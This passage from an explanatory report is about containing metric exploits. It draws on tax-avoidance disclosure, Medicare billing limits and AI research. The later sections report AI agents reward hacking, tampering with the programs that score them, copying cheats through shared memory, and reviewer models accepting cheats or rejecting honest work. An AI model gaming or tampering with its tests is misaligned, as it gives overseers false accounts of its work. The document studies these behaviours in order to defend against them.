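Vaid's warnings reduced cheating even though they pointed to the faulty test, but every agent could already run that test and see it fail. A warning about a better-hidden weakness could increase cheating. An operator can lower that risk by naming the prohibited result, such as recording a job that nobody did, without describing the method or how well it worked. It can also privately contact the exploiters' known associates, who are the most likely to have heard of the method already.

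### When containment is worth its cost

Containment has the best chance when the exploit is hard to discover and spreads mostly by copying. The operator also has to find nearly all the exploiters and remove each one before someone copies them. In the starting case, an exploiter attracts a copier in about ten days, so an operator that needs seven weeks to confirm a case is too slow, however severe its penalties. The operator must also keep banned users from returning easily and delete any code, notes or messages they leave behind.

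The operator has to weigh this against the work of investigating sellers and the harm of mistaken bans. Both are easier to justify for a short period than indefinitely, so containment is most valuable when a repair to the metric is already under way. If a repair will be ready on day 40, doing nothing leaves the top 100 full of exploiters for 15 days. Banning all 61 on day 20 keeps honest sellers on the list until the repair arrives, although from about day 34 the list would be no better than a random pick. A second round of bans around day 33 would keep it better than random until the repair.

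## Acting on promoters, shared tools and the metric itself

Bans delay an exploit but leave the metric open to it. For a more lasting effect, the operator can act on the promoters who sell the exploit, the tools that carry it or the metric that rewards it. Most of the evidence on promoters comes from tax authorities. Researchers have tested reviews and metric repairs on AI agents.

### How early disclosure works

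HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used to find most avoidance schemes by analysing tax returns. These arrived months after the end of the tax year, so promoters could keep selling a scheme in the meantime. Under the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes rules (DOTAS), introduced in 2004, promoters have to report certain schemes to HMRC. Since 2011 they have had to do so as soon as they start marketing a scheme.

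HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025), a public consultation, explains who has to report avoidance schemes. A scheme is reportable if it has at least one of the law's "hallmarks", which are features typical of avoidance, and a tax advantage is one of its main expected benefits. The client must report the scheme if the promoter is based abroad and doesn't report it, or is a lawyer who can't because of legal privilege. A company that designs a scheme for its own use must report it.

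HMRC then gives the scheme a reference number. The promoter passes the number to clients, who enter it on their tax returns. The promoter also sends HMRC a list of clients every quarter. According to HMRC's staff manual *Finding avoidance*, these lists help show how widely people use a scheme and how much tax is at risk. The lists can mislead because a listed client may be an intermediary or may never go through with the scheme.

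HMRC can also make users of a disclosed scheme pay the disputed tax upfront. Users get the money back if the scheme turns out to work, but they can no longer keep it during a dispute that may last for years.

The marketplace operator could introduce a similar rule. Vendors would register the tools or services they offer to sellers and receive a number, which sellers would enter on their accounts. After confirming one false completion, the operator could immediately find every other account with the same number.

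The United States and the European Union have related rules. The IRS publishes descriptions of "listed transactions", which taxpayers and their advisers must then report. Advisers must also keep client lists and supply them on request. The EU's rules, known as DAC6, cover cross-border arrangements that have certain features, called hallmarks. They can therefore catch schemes that officials have never seen, whereas the IRS can list only those it already knows about. Advisers generally have 30 days to report an arrangement to their national authority, and member states share the reports.

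### Did disclosure reduce the number of schemes?

The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012) evaluated DOTAS after eight years. Promoters had disclosed 2,289 schemes.

| Tax year | New schemes disclosed |
|---|---|
| 2004-05 | 503 |
| 2005-06 | 607 |
| 2006-07 | 346 |
| 2007-08 | 277 |
| 2008-09 | 130 |
| 2009-10 | 177 |
| 2010-11 | 118 |
| 2011-12 | 131 |

Disclosures fell even though the government extended the rules to more taxes and more types of scheme. They kept falling after the evaluation. Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013) reported 77 disclosures in the year to September 2013, down from 121 the year before. A later ministerial answer, published by Parallel Parliament, gave the total fall since 2005-06 as more than 95%.

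Early warning helped the government close loopholes sooner. Parliament made 93 changes to tax law to counter avoidance between 2004 and 2012, though it might have made some of them without DOTAS.

Closing loopholes sooner also makes new schemes less profitable. The programmer who spent $90,000 on a marketplace exploit and earns $900 per sale loses $36,000 if the operator blocks it after 60 sales. But a variant that gets round the block and costs only $9,000 to develop breaks even after ten sales. An operator that blocks one version at a time may therefore stop new designs without stopping variants.

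The British evidence fits this pattern. HMRC had identified 82 variants of one scheme, in which partnerships created artificial losses for their members to set against other income. When a law in March 2007 countered them, promoters developed another scheme based on tax relief for interest payments. By 2012 it had about 900 users and put an estimated £1.1 billion of tax at risk. The National Audit Office found no evidence that the use of avoidance schemes was falling.

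A fall in disclosures can also mean that promoters are hiding more schemes. HMRC cited the decline as a reason to consider tougher penalties for non-disclosure. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)* describes using payroll data to find schemes that promoters had hidden. It attributes a rise in known users in 2017-18 mainly to better detection.

Other figures suggest the market did shrink. HMRC estimates that the tax lost to schemes marketed to individuals fell from £1.5 billion in 2005-06 to about £0.5 billion. The estimate is only illustrative, and because DOTAS wasn't the only change in those years, it doesn't show how much of the fall came from disclosure. About 36,000 individuals were still using a scheme in 2022-23.

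### Conservation easements after the 2017 notice

Listing a scheme doesn't necessarily stop promoters from selling it. In the United States, a landowner who permanently gives up the right to develop a piece of land can deduct the lost value from taxable income. This arrangement is called a conservation easement. Promoters turned it into a tax shelter by selling investors shares in partnerships that owned land. Appraisers greatly overstated the land's development value, and the investors deducted several times what they had paid.

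In December 2016 the IRS listed these deals in Notice 2017-10, which covered offers of deductions worth at least two and a half times the investment. Promoters kept selling them, and years later the IRS still included them in its annual list of the worst tax scams. In December 2022 Congress changed the law to deny most such partnerships a deduction of more than two and a half times what the partners had put in.

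Congress still had to act, which suggests that listing wasn't enough, but the history doesn't show how many more deals promoters would have sold without the listing. In November 2022 the US Tax Court held that the IRS should have consulted the public before issuing the notice.

KPMG, by contrast, stopped selling BLIPS after the IRS listed it. A large accounting firm has other business and a reputation to protect, while a specialist promoter may have neither. Tax experts told the National Audit Office that Britain's larger accounting firms had become less active in avoidance, leaving most schemes to small specialists. An operator that publicises an exploit may likewise drive out its most respectable promoters and leave the most determined.

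### Penalties for promoters

Penalties under DOTAS were initially too small to deter anyone. Between September 2007 and the 2012 evaluation, HMRC opened 365 enquiries into possible failures to disclose a scheme and imposed 11 penalties of £5,000 each. Some promoters charged each client at least that much. A promoter could also avoid the penalty by getting a legal opinion that the scheme didn't need disclosing.

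HMRC later gained stronger powers, including the power to order a promoter to stop selling a scheme. By the end of 2024 it had issued 21 penalties, totalling more than £41 million, for disobeying such orders. It had also forced 48 schemes into the disclosure system.

Penalties are harder to collect than to issue. TaxWatch's *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024) judged that HMRC was unlikely to collect a £1 million penalty from one promoter, and found evidence that nobody had prosecuted a promoter for tax avoidance in the previous five years. HMRC can also fine people who enable abusive schemes, but TaxWatch (2025) reports that it did so fewer than five times a year between 2020-21 and 2023-24.

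The estimated number of promoters fell after 2012 and then levelled off. HMRC believed that 50 to 100 were active in 2012. Ross Martin, a tax information website, reports that 20 to 30 remained in 2019-20, and HMRC gave the same range in 2025. These totals don't show whether the same businesses remained or whether new ones replaced some that had closed.

The government's latest approach is to cut off the services that promoters rely on. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance schemes* (2025) proposed a ban on promoting any scheme with no realistic prospect of working. HMRC could require banks, insurers and social media companies to stop serving promoters who break this ban or an order to stop. These measures were to take effect with the Finance Act 2026, which became law on 18 March 2026, according to ICAEW's *The Finance Act*. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance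 on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026) reports that since that date HMRC has been able to impose DOTAS penalties without a tribunal's approval.

It is too early to judge the results, and the government forecast that the measures would have a negligible effect on tax revenue. Tax Adviser's *Finance Bill 2025-26* points out that most of the remaining promoters are at least partly offshore, and may be hard to reach. But even an offshore promoter needs to find clients and collect their money, so the suppliers who help with this may be easier to act against than the promoter.

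### Recalling a shared tool

A faulty tool can have hundreds of users who don't know they are using an exploit, so the operator should start by repairing the tool rather than punishing them. In a recall, the tool's maintainers withdraw the bad version and offer a corrected one. Until that is ready, the operator can use version pinning, which keeps a program on a chosen version.

If the marketplace's faulty job-tracking library is version 4, the operator could ask its 400 users to return to version 3 within hours, while the maintainers work on a fix. But sellers who stay on the old version also miss unrelated improvements, including security fixes.

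Some sellers will keep version 4 because they benefit from it. If 90% of the 400 return to version 3, the other 40 can still take 40 of the top 100 places. Under the completion rates assumed earlier, sellers on the list would then finish 57% of jobs, compared with 67% for sellers picked at random. The operator should therefore also stop counting completions recorded by version 4.

A notice to users should tell them which version to install, which past scores will change and when the operator will stop accepting the old version. The notice also helps separate innocent users from deliberate ones, since a seller that disguises version 4 as version 3 after receiving it can hardly claim not to know. HMRC similarly uses payroll data to identify people who may have joined a tax avoidance scheme, and writes to them within two months to explain how to leave.

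Deleting the original entry is not enough to remove an exploit from shared memory, because agents may have copied it into other notes. Agents that read the entry may also still have it in their current conversation. The operator can find these agents in the access log and restart them, since the carry-over in Vaid's experiments mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over. Any notes they pass on still need checking, and restarting them can lose useful work.

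Clearing the memory won't remove the exploit from a model that has already been trained on it. The developer would need to retrain an earlier version of the model on examples that have passed a stricter check. Neither Vaid nor Hu and colleagues tested a full recall, so it is unclear how quickly an exploit would fade after one.

### Reviewing work before it spreads

An operator can also have agents' work reviewed before others see it. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review on programs written from their Qwen-based source's plans, which often recommended cheating.

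For self-review, they asked each agent to check whether its program solved the problem or only gamed the tests, and let it rewrite the program before submitting it. This reduced cheating in every model they tested, but most models still cheated sometimes. The question didn't describe any particular cheat, so an operator could ask it without teaching agents an exploit.

They also asked a separate agent to act as a senior engineer and accept or reject each program. These reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers accepted more cheats when they also saw a message that all the tests had passed. The message was accurate, but the cheats worked by fooling those tests, so passing them was no evidence of honest work. A reviewer should therefore judge the work without seeing the score it is supposed to check.

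In another experiment, Hu and colleagues tested 13 models as reviewers. The agents received the reviewer's objections and could try again, with up to four rejections allowed per problem. Every reviewer reduced the share of problems that ended with a delivered cheat, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero. But even the reviewers that accepted almost no cheats rejected some solutions that the researchers had checked by hand and found genuine.

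Rejecting honest work wastes effort and can also help an exploit to spread, because fewer honest solutions are left to dilute the cheats. If a reviewer filters the solutions that agents learn from, the propagation factor R becomes

R × (chance of accepting a cheat / chance of accepting other passing work)

Suppose R is 3.40, the highest estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reviewer that accepts 20% of cheats and 80% of honest solutions reduces R to 0.85, so a small share of cheats will shrink. If it accepts 20% of cheats but only 50% of honest solutions, R is 1.36 and the share will grow. Both results assume that the reviewer's accuracy doesn't change as cheats become more common, and that agents respond to reviewed examples as they do to unreviewed ones.

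Hu and colleagues found that combining several agents' work prevented cheating least well on problems that the honest agents couldn't solve. They gave another agent four solutions to the same problem, one of them from a trained cheater, and asked it for a final version. When at least one honest agent had also passed the tests, the final version almost never cheated. When only the cheater had passed, Claude Opus 4.7's final version cheated 23% of the time if the cheater was based on Qwen and 43% if it was based on Gemma.

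### Changing what the metric rewards

Reviewers and recalls don't change the incentive to cheat. In another of Hu and colleagues' experiments, an agent assigned each task to one of four programmers after seeing their earlier work and how often it had passed the tests. Several of the models that played the assigning agent gave more tasks to the programmer trained to cheat than to an untrained version of the same model. A flawed metric can therefore send more work to cheaters even if the agent using it never cheats.

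One way to repair a metric is to hide part of the test. The marketplace operator could pose as a buyer and send each seller ordinary-looking jobs whose results it can check. If exploiters finish none of them and the best honest sellers finish 95%, flagging sellers who fail two in a row would catch every exploiter but only about one in 400 of those honest sellers. Sellers could evade this by learning to recognise the test jobs and doing only those properly, so the operator would have to keep changing them.

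Under delayed acceptance, the operator waits before counting work towards the score. If the operator takes ten days to confirm a false completion, it could leave every completion out of the ranking for ten days. Most exploiters would then gain nothing before the operator caught them, and rivals would have less reason to copy them. But honest newcomers would also have to wait, and a seller could still pose as its own buyer and confirm the work.

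A cap limits how much any user can gain. Suppose the marketplace caps the completion score at the level of its 100 best honest sellers and chooses at random among those tied at the cap. With 100 exploiters, about half the sellers on the list would be honest, compared with none without the cap. In the starting case, though, the list still becomes worse than a random pick on day 17, only about three days later than without the cap. Caps help more when the harm depends on how much each user takes, as it does in medical billing.

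The operator can also change the rules. The National Audit Office found that narrow changes to tax law often led to variants that avoided the new conditions, while making the law longer and more complex. HMRC therefore began recommending broader rules based on principles. In the marketplace, a ban on splitting a job into ten parts would leave sellers free to split it into nine. A rule counting several tasks for the same buyer and purpose as one job would be harder to avoid, but the operator would sometimes have to judge whether two tasks had the same purpose.

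### The 2010 payment limit in Miami

In 2010, after home health billing had surged in Miami, Medicare sharply restricted outlier payments, the extra money agencies could receive for patients who needed unusually expensive care. O'Malley and colleagues found that Miami's home health billing fell particularly steeply that year.

The government had also been prosecuting fraud there since 2007. Billing kept rising until 2009, so prosecutions alone didn't quickly reverse the trend. Billing fell suddenly in the year of the new limit, which suggests the limit was the main cause.

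Prosecutions may have had an effect despite the timing. Billing might have risen even faster without them, and other agencies may have believed they could be caught only after several years of convictions. Billing also fell in other regions that federal prosecutors had targeted. O'Malley and colleagues consider both explanations likely, and cite research that found whistleblower cases had a deterrent effect worth $6.80 for each dollar of settlement.

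A better test would compare Miami agencies that had relied heavily on outlier payments with those that had rarely claimed them. Both groups faced the same prosecutors, but the limit would have affected the first much more. If billing fell equally in both, the limit probably wasn't the main cause.

Agencies could have responded to the limit by claiming more ordinary payments. The figures cover all home health billing, so the fall shows that agencies didn't fully replace the lost money this way. The figures don't show whether anyone moved to another kind of medical fraud. Under the limit, an honest agency could also lose money if it treated many patients who really needed expensive care.

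### Hardening the tests of AI agents

Two studies from 2026 suggest that operators can prevent much cheating by AI agents by protecting the test itself. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. In the ordinary version, agents could read files that revealed answers or change code that affected their scores. Thaman based this version on common practice and added no deliberate weaknesses.

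The hardened version restricted which files agents could read, protected the scoring code, varied intermediate results and checked that agents had completed each step. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the protections didn't noticeably hinder honest work. Protecting the scoring process was the most effective single measure, reducing exploits by about 42%, and restricting file access reduced them by about 37%.

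The remaining risk depends on task difficulty. In a separate comparison, Thaman made the honest solutions harder without adding new ways to cheat, and all 13 models cheated more. The cheating rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The latter increase could be chance, but the pattern across models is clear. A test that looks safe on easy tasks may therefore need checking again on hard ones.

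Hidden tests may also encourage attempts to cheat. When agents had to complete a chain of tasks, exploits rose sharply once the chain included a step they couldn't check for themselves. Hidden tests can still keep these attempts from being rewarded, but the operator should expect more attempts.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studied agents that trained small machine-learning models and could edit the program that measured the results. The agents tampered with that program in half of the runs, though no one had told them to cheat. When the researchers calculated the score with a protected copy instead, tampering could no longer affect the score, but the typical run took 25% to 31% longer.

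Protecting the scoring program doesn't prevent every exploit. Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks that tried both to change the scoring program and to train on the test answers. Protecting the program stopped only the tampering, and blocking access to the answers stopped only the training on them, so it took both defences to stop the attacks completely. The ordinary agents never tried to read the answers, but they might have started to if tampering had stopped working.

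Both studies used models much weaker than today's best. Thaman's were from 2024 and 2025, and Atinafu and Cohen used small open models. Stronger agents may find ways round these protections, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well the same defences would work now. Still, letting agents edit tests is an unnecessary risk, and protecting the tests takes much less work than investigating every suspicious score.

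### The first day, week and month

On the first day, the operator should save the relevant records, software versions and messages before changing anything. OpenAI accidentally erased its agents' first message board when it rebuilt a server. The operator should then stop the exploit from earning rewards. In the marketplace, it could return to a ranking from before the earliest known false completion and stop counting new completions. This is unfair to sellers that have honestly improved since then, so it should be temporary.

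On the first day, the operator should also compare the exploiters' software versions and payments. If many share a tool, blocking the faulty version may stop most of the spread within hours. The operator should immediately tell the tool's maintainers and the operators of other metrics that use the same check.

During the first week, the operator can repair the check and ask isolated copies of the sellers' models to get round it. If a promoter is involved, the operator should demand a list of clients and ask payment services to stop handling the promoter's sales. Users of a faulty tool should receive instructions for replacing it. Bans are most useful shortly before the repaired check starts, because exploiters then have little time to return.

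By the end of the month, the operator should have corrected past scores and replaced any narrow emergency rule with a broader one. It should also audit a random sample of all sellers, since a fall in known cases may only mean that exploiters are hiding better. If it thoroughly checks 100 randomly chosen sellers and finds no exploiters, then exploiters probably make up less than about 3% of all sellers.

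This timetable is far too slow for AI agents that share a channel. OpenAI's agents had a general cheat within four hours. For a metric like theirs, scoring has to pause automatically, and the work planned for the first week may have to start within an hour.

If few people know about an exploit, the operator should usually wait until the repair works before publishing, and then describe the prohibited result rather than the method. If a promoter is already advertising the exploit, secrecy mostly protects the promoter, so the operator should warn potential clients immediately. HMRC has published details of schemes and their promoters since April 2022, and had named 135 schemes and 129 promoters by the end of 2024.

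Publishing a list can lead people to assume that anything missing from it is allowed. HMRC warns that it doesn't approve avoidance schemes, and that a scheme's absence from its list doesn't mean the scheme works. A marketplace operator should include a similar warning, or promoters could advertise an unlisted exploit as approved.
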